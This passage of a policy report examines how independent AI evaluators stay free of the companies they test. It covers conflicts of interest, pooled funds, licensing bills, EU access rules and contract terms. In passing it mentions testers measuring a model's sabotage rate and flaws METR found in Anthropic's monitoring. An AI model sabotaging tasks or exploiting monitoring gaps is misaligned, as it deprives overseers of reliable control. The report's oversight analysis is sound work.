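The "No" was accurate because the person was still discussing the job and did not yet have it. But a reader who saw only that answer would have missed the most important personal conflict in the assessment.

The timing made the conflict worse. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A new employee would presumably receive some pay in shares, so the evaluator may have had a personal interest in how investors saw the company.

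Bak-Coleman does not describe how far the talks had gone or what the evaluator contributed, or identify any conclusion that the talks changed. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, since he could hardly have raised the problem otherwise. Taking the evaluator off the project would have been safer, but METR's team had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people. METR might have lost much of its knowledge of Anthropic's systems by removing one of them halfway through.

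### Bak-Coleman's criticisms and the text of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman published two posts about the Forum, on 28 November and 3 December 2026. In response to the first, which covered evaluators' funders and former employers, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He reports no other reply, but the Forum has had little time to answer the second post, which is about AEF-1.

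He complains that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, that about a third cite the Forum's own members, and that none cites the large literature on conflicts of interest. He also compares the standard's 19 pages with the single page that medical journal editors use, but AEF-1 covers more than conflicts of interest. His point about the missing literature matters more, because other fields have found workable answers to several of the problems he raises.

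The employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, which leaves out anyone who resigned last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o.

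He is right about the question but goes too far in concluding that such a person could "still be considered independent" under AEF-1. The general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict, and a recent job at the tested company could easily be one. But that duty works only if the evaluator notices the conflict and thinks it relevant. METR disclosed the job talks in November without being specifically asked about them, but the checklist in its spring report did not include the former OpenAI employee. A question about the past four years would have been harder to overlook than the general duty.

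Neither researcher has necessarily done anything wrong. Former employees often know a company's weak points, which may be why an evaluator hires them. Readers could still reasonably want to know that they used to work there.

Section 2.2 bars the tested company from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar the company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator that tested OpenAI without breaching that section, although the evaluator would have to disclose any Anthropic stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. He accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

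This looks like a gap in the text, and an odd one, because the employment question mentions direct competitors. The Forum could borrow a rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. When they write medical guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. That member may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

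In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded, gives his shares to his sister and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would cover the sister's shares. The text on equity appears to extend to a spouse, an equivalent partner and dependants, but a sister is usually none of these. The general duty should still cover her shares, since few people would consider them irrelevant.

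It is harder to write a rule about friendship. SE Gyges, criticising METR's social ties, noted that an accountant would generally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone they were auditing. But so many people in AI safety know one another that a question about friends might get a "yes" in almost every report, and readers would learn little. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone on the team has lived with, dated or worked closely with the people whose decisions they are assessing.

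**Donors.** In the same example, the founder's father has invested in the AI company, and his charity funds the evaluator. Section 2.2 would not apply here either, because the father is not the company under test. Section 2.4 might, but evaluators do not always know what their donors own, especially if the money comes through a pooled fund. They could ask large donors to declare any holdings in AI companies. Taken literally, METR's ban on donations from AI company employees does not cover outside investors or former employees who have kept their shares.

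Bak-Coleman's fifth and most serious criticism of AEF-1 is that it cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Adding a question about this to the checklist would not solve the problem, because almost every evaluator has this hope and disclosing it would not help much.

### The Forum's letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), had already asked for more than AEF-1 requires, at least for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed it in a personal capacity in September. Transluce now puts the number of signatories above 200.

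According to the letter, organisations that embed evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or have other significant business with them. They should also refuse any payment or other reward that depends on their findings. The ownership ban would cover all frontier AI companies, so Anthropic could not own an evaluator that tests OpenAI. The letter does not specify whether a minority stake counts as ownership, so Goodfire's position is unclear.

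Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator on the day the letter appeared, although the two companies already did significant business with each other.

The phrase "other reward" usefully covers more than money. A company would clearly breach the condition if it promised an assessor a job or future access in return for a favourable report. But companies seldom need to make such promises, because an assessor might hope that a mild report would help their chances even if nobody had suggested it. The November job talks would breach the condition only if the job depended on what METR found.

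The letter comes closer than AEF-1 to addressing that hope. It asks for protection against retaliation when evaluators use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. This protection should include secure funding and safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators communicate directly and promptly with company boards, so that an assessor could report pressure from managers.

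These protections are harder to write into a contract than a ban on bonuses. A company that does not invite an evaluator back can say that its priorities have changed, and the evaluator will rarely be able to prove otherwise. A contract could require the company to give written reasons for ending the relationship and let the evaluator publish them. That would not guarantee another invitation, but it would make giving a false reason more awkward. The letter is not binding on any company, and its signatories wrote that conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

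### Evaluators' own policies

METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. To apply the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman used to criticize METR, staff write down the full details of a conflict and how the people affected contributed to the work, then imagine publishing all of it.

This test is broader than the AEF-1 employment question because it doesn't limit which ties count. It can cover a job offer, a friendship or a former employer, and it also considers what the person did. An assessor who was in job talks but only checked chart formatting would probably pass. If the same person had drafted the conclusion on catastrophic risk, many readers would trust the report less.

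However, METR's staff have to guess how a stranger would react to people the staff know and like. They may also judge each tie minor on its own, while a reader who saw all the ties together might disagree. An outside reviewer with no connection to the field could apply the same test more convincingly.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. Outside its contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

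Apollo takes fees that METR would refuse, but its rule may be stricter on free tokens. If Apollo used them for its general research, as METR does, they could well count as a grant outside a contract. A gift can leave the recipient with a vaguer sense of obligation than a market-rate fee for a known piece of work. Even under Apollo's policy, though, the fee gives it a reason to want the next contract.

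Apollo's recusal rule is clear about shares but less clear about jobs. An assessor negotiating a salary with the tested company arguably has a financial interest in it, and stating this explicitly would strengthen the policy.

The companies' stated conditions are narrower. OpenAI promises not to make payment contingent on results, and Anthropic has a rule against equity and dependence, but neither would have prevented the job talks. Anthropic could have prevented them by agreeing not to discuss employment with METR's assessors until the report was out. This would put the duty on the company making the offer, which seems fair because it has more to gain from hiring assessors than METR has from losing them.

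### Shares, registers and cooling-off periods

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes stricter terms borrowed from older kinds of auditing. Lead auditors could not hold direct equity in the companies they audit. Public registers would list auditors' ties, and people would have to observe a cooling-off period between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits.

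The ban on direct equity removes a conflict that AEF-1 would only require an evaluator to disclose. The word "direct" matters more once AI companies are publicly listed, because pension and index funds may then buy their shares, and a ban on any exposure could disqualify almost everyone with a pension. The ban is easiest to justify for lead auditors, who have the most influence over the conclusions, although a junior tester who decides which odd results to ignore can influence them too.

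A register lets readers follow a person or organisation over time, which a disclosure at the end of a single report does not. Suppose three of an evaluator's five senior staff join the same AI company over four years. Each report might mention one departure or none, so only someone who saw the departures listed together would notice the pattern. Journalists could also use a register to check the past employment declared in a report's checklist. However, someone has to keep the register up to date and penalise false entries, and AI evaluation has no professional regulator to do so.

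US financial auditing already has cooling-off periods. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. The company can still hire the person, but must then find another auditor. AI companies would have more trouble complying with a similar rule, because far fewer organisations can evaluate their models.

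A waiting period can leave most of the temptation of a job in place. Suppose an assessor earns $150,000 a year and could earn $600,000 a year at the company for the next four years. The job is worth an extra $1.8 million. If a mild report raises the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, its expected value to the assessor is $180,000. A one-year wait cuts the extra earnings to $1.35 million and the value of the mild report to $135,000, so three-quarters of the incentive remains.

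The one-year wait also prevents an assessor from joining a company immediately after finishing a report on it, which gives outsiders time to find mistakes in the report before its author moves there. But the wait could make evaluators less attractive employers. A young researcher choosing between METR and an AI company may be unwilling to take a job that rules out better-paid ones for a year after leaving. An evaluator could pay departing staff during the wait, although this would be expensive for a small nonprofit.

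### Endorsement rules for reviewers with early access

People who review new models in public come under different rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, revised its guides on endorsements in 2023. Under the guides, an endorser should clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The guides list payment, free products and "early access to a product" as possible connections.

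A developer who praises a new model after using it before release may have to disclose the early access, even if the company didn't pay them. This depends partly on what readers already assume. Most readers of a detailed review on launch day can probably guess that the reviewer had the model early, but they are less likely to guess that the company paid for the reviewer's time. Simon Willison's review of GPT-5, which disclosed both, is a good example.

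The guides explain how the Commission interprets the law against deceptive practices, but they are not binding law. In a particular case, the Commission would still have to prove that someone broke the underlying law. It can act against advertisers, endorsers and agencies that arrange endorsements. Its authority generally does not extend to genuine nonprofits, so it would mostly not cover METR and Transluce, but it would cover Accenture and Goodfire.

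An evaluator's technical report is not usually an advertisement, but a company that quotes it in one could turn it into an endorsement. The guides treat a film critic's review this way once the film's producer uses an extract in advertising. Similarly, an AI company that put an evaluator's praise on a sales page might have to disclose the free tokens or early access it had given the evaluator. But the guides protect people who buy products, so they do little for a legislator who reads the full report to decide whether a model is dangerous.

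### The limits of disclosure

Readers learn from a disclosure that a tie exists, but not how much it affected the report. For example, the two testers who reviewed the same 1,000 runs of a model put the rate of sabotage at 0.9% and 1.7%. A reader who sees only the first figure and learns that the tester was hoping for a job at the company still doesn't know whether to double it, add a little or leave it alone. Publishing the 14 doubtful cases would be more useful, because others could then classify them.

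Readers may also correct too little for a disclosed conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice even more, and the guessers did not discount it enough to make up the difference. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The effect may be weaker among professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosure is harmless.

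A patient who learns that their doctor owns shares in a drug company can ask another doctor, but the public often can't get a second opinion on an unreleased model because only the evaluators the company invited have seen it. The problem is greater when the company has removed much of the evidence. In November, METR disclosed both the redactions and the job talks, so readers knew that they had reason for caution and that they could not check most of the evidence themselves.

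Recusal can deal with one assessor's conflict if a colleague is able to take over, but not with a conflict that the whole organisation shares. If Larkfield needs the company's model for next year's research, its director, its board and all five of its testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so replacing one of them with another would change very little.

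## Moving payment and access out of the tested company's control

Even with disclosure and recusal, an evaluator such as Larkfield still depends on its client. Some researchers and legislators therefore want someone other than the tested company to control the evaluator's selection, payment and access.

Changing only who pays or only who controls access may achieve little. If an outside body paid the fee but the company still controlled access, an evaluator who wrote a harsh report could lose just as many future invitations. New payment rules alone would therefore help evaluators of public models most and those who work on unreleased models least.

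### A pooled fund paid for by AI companies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and assessors would have to stop working on a company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

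If five companies each paid $30 million, they would raise $150 million, about twice what donors recently committed to METR. But a company that disliked the results could stop paying. Meta faced a similar problem when it set up its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into an irrevocable trust, so the company could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

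Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay for evaluations. Under their design, an oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and a separate fund administrator collects fees from companies in advance, assigns the evaluators and pays them. Companies and evaluators have no role in governing the administrator. It pays evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect, and pays no extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Some of the money goes into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block its use.

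The US precedents for this design are only partly similar. Compulsory fees from listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises those companies' auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees to the Food and Drug Administration likewise pay for the agency's review of trials that the companies have mostly run themselves. These cases show that a law can make an industry pay for its own supervision, but neither tests a fund that hires the auditors. The Gujarat trial tested such a fund, although it changed several other things at the same time.

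A fund could also make evaluators dependent on it. If it became the only large buyer of evaluations, an evaluator that annoyed the fund's administrator might lose nearly all its income, rather than one client as it would today. The fund would also have to cover computing as well as staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. A fund would have to buy such credits from the company under investigation, unless the law required the company to supply them.

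### Public money and donations

With public funding, a government sets the priorities and taxpayers cover the cost. The government can employ its own testers, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or hire outsiders, as the European AI Office does through its small contract with METR. The tested company then has no fee to withhold. However, Kalkar and colleagues point out that political changes, budget restrictions and salary caps can weaken a government body. An institute that cannot pay competitive salaries may keep losing its best testers to the companies they test.

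Governments and industry can also split the cost of testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Two sponsors with different interests probably find it harder to steer the results than one would, but the arrangement works only if the government is willing to keep paying its share.

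Publicly funded institutes may still lack control over their tests, and an institute that cannot run a test itself cannot check the published result. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any of the models. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models.

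Donors usually attach fewer conditions to a particular evaluation. Adan and colleagues count a grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The evaluator loses the security of a grant when the funding period ends. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and donors can also lose interest in a subject before its risks are gone.

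### Assignment by a third party

A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a more elaborate procedure for AI. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan covering the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject bidders with inadequate expertise or security before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or choose competitively. The company could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.

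That limit on objections is important. Take the earlier example of five competent evaluators, two of whom are easy to reassure. A company that chooses its own evaluator can hire one of those two every time, while a random draw gives it one of them 40% of the time. If the company could reject any two evaluators without giving a reason, it would remove the two strictest, raising its chance to 67%.

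Random assignment also needs enough candidates. If three of the five had recently worked for the company or held its shares, the draw would be between the other two, and the company could easily guess who would be assigned.

### Licensed verification organisations

A licensing system limits who may evaluate AI, but it can still let the tested company choose among licence holders. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would work this way. A federal official would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that assessments would take place at least every six months, and that verifiers would see unredacted material and could lose their licences for losing their independence.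 In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Credit ratings show how this design can fail. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government designated the rating agencies, but banks chose among them and paid them. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. A licensing body could guard against the same problem with AI verifiers by checking a random sample of their work, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and suspending those whose conclusions the evidence does not support.

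A June 2026 draft of another federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would stop a company from suing a verifier over an honest but damaging report. It might also stop injured people from suing a verifier that carelessly declared a dangerous system safe.

States have moved faster. Connecticut can approve up to five verification organisations under a pilot. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, although each developer hires its own auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says California's SB 813 will require verifiers to be independent of the organisations they assess, and a companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. BSA, the software trade association, called SB 813 premature because the state had not decided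 which uses of AI need an independent audit.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

### Legal rights of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice, and describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but learn little else about the model. At the middle level, they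 can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. At the highest level, they can examine all of its internals and train it further.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match these levels to phrases in the Code, from "best practice" up to "more innovative" processes, but this is their own reading, and a company could argue that the lowest level was appropriate for its model. The amount of time testers should get is also open to dispute. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

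The European Commission has much firmer powers of its own. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what it may demand:

- The model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, along with its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it.
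- Any level of access that the company gives its own employees.
- Access by a fixed deadline, without technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.
- An end to any logging that could track what the Commission's testers do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

The rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can end METR's access with an email, but it would have to weigh a fine of that size before refusing access to the Commission.

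The Commission also chooses the experts. It can pick them from a standing list, appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use ordinary procurement. The tested company may submit reasoned objections but has no veto. These rules come closer to third-party assignment than any others now in force.

The final text is stricter about independence than the March 2026 draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, criticized the draft for not requiring experts to declare their interests and asked for a way to remove those who lost their independence. The final version requires a declaration and lets the Commission end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on an expert's independence. But the Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on experts joining an AI company after an evaluation. The Commission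 also has to do no more than "take into account" an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, while the EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

These rights belong to the Commission, so METR or a university can use them only if the Commission appoints it. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not require the Commission to publish what its experts find, although Uuk had asked for published summaries. Experts could therefore have far better access than METR has had at any company, but the public could learn less.

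### Testing without permission

Researchers can study a released model without an invitation, but the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue if their tests break its terms of use. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, for example, they may have to ask it to.

A legal safe harbour would stop the company from suing researchers who act in good faith, and a technical one would stop it from suspending their accounts. Some cybersecurity programmes already offer legal safe harbours. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside AI evaluators to make the industry more transparent.

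Since these researchers need no invitation, the company has much less power to reward lenient ones. Good faith is hard to define in a way that stops a criminal from claiming to have been doing research. A safe harbour could require researchers to report dangerous findings privately first and to take no more data than the test needs. It would not give them access to unreleased models, so it would not help anyone find a danger before the public is exposed to it.

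### What exists in December 2026

Several governments have passed laws on outside evaluation, but most of them leave the choice of evaluator with the company:

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | AI companies | Proposal |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund's administrator | AI companies | Proposal |
| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | Exist; access mostly by agreement |
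| Donor-funded evaluators | The company and evaluator, by agreement | Donors | Exist |
| European Commission evaluations | The Commission | Presumably the EU budget | Rules in force since August |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | The company | The company | Law passed; audits start in 2028 |
| Voluntary verification in California | The company | Presumably the company | Law passed; designation criteria due by 2028 |
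| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the company | Bill before Congress |
| Statutory safe harbour for AI testing in the US | Nobody; researchers choose themselves | Researchers or their funders | Proposal |

### Costs and risks

**Security.** Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators could also work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, or carry know-how from one company to the next. The theft of METR's credits showed that even a leading evaluator can make a basic security mistake. Temporary accounts, work on company premises and logs of what each tester opened all reduce the danger. But the Commission may order a company to switch such logs off, which would stop the company from watching what testers were looking for but make a leak harder to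 trace. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs sealed unless something went wrong.

Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the companies. Uuk would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028 with no restrictions based on past ties, and apply stricter rules after that. This would mean accepting weaker independence for two years in order to build a larger profession. The tradeoff seems reasonable when applied to the people who run the tests, but less so for those who write the conclusions.

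**Capture.** A government that wants AI to bring growth or military advantage has its own reasons to prefer mild reports. Companies can also influence what happens after a harsh one. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, an evaluator with secure funding and full access could report a serious fault below that threshold and nobody would be required to act.

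Companies have given METR some of its best access voluntarily, and they may help less if the law compels them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry had already resisted the audits and data sharing in the June draft. A company could obey an order by handing over the weights and thousands of documents, but have its lawyers sit in on every interview. Evaluators would then have the files but might not get the explanations they also need. METR said that some of the flaws it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems.

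Kalkar and colleagues propose a partial remedy for companies that do not cooperate with evaluators. An evaluator could formally report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over access. The proposal would put pressure on a company only if it needed a pass, for example to release a model or win a government contract.

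### Contract terms that keep access open

Most evaluators will have to rely on contracts for some time. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper on embedded assessments written mainly at the research organisation GovAI, recommend terms that would make it harder for a company to restrict access partway through a review. Under these terms, the two sides would agree before the work starts which systems, staff and documents the evaluators can use. This access would match that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers.

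The contract should also require the company to grant unforeseen requests for access to relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it would have to tell the evaluators why. The company would promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports and explain whether any redactions affected their conclusions.

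The recommendations include no penalty for a company that breaks these terms. A contract could add one by requiring two weeks' written notice before any cut in access and letting the evaluator publish the company's reasons. It could also require a third party to hold the whole fee from the start, so the evaluator is paid even if the company ends the review early.

Suppose Larkfield had such a contract when the company threatened, in the fourth week, to end the test unless Larkfield dropped a finding. Larkfield would have those two weeks to finish the most important tests, would still receive its fee, and could tell the public why the review had stopped. The company could still choose not to invite Larkfield back the following year.
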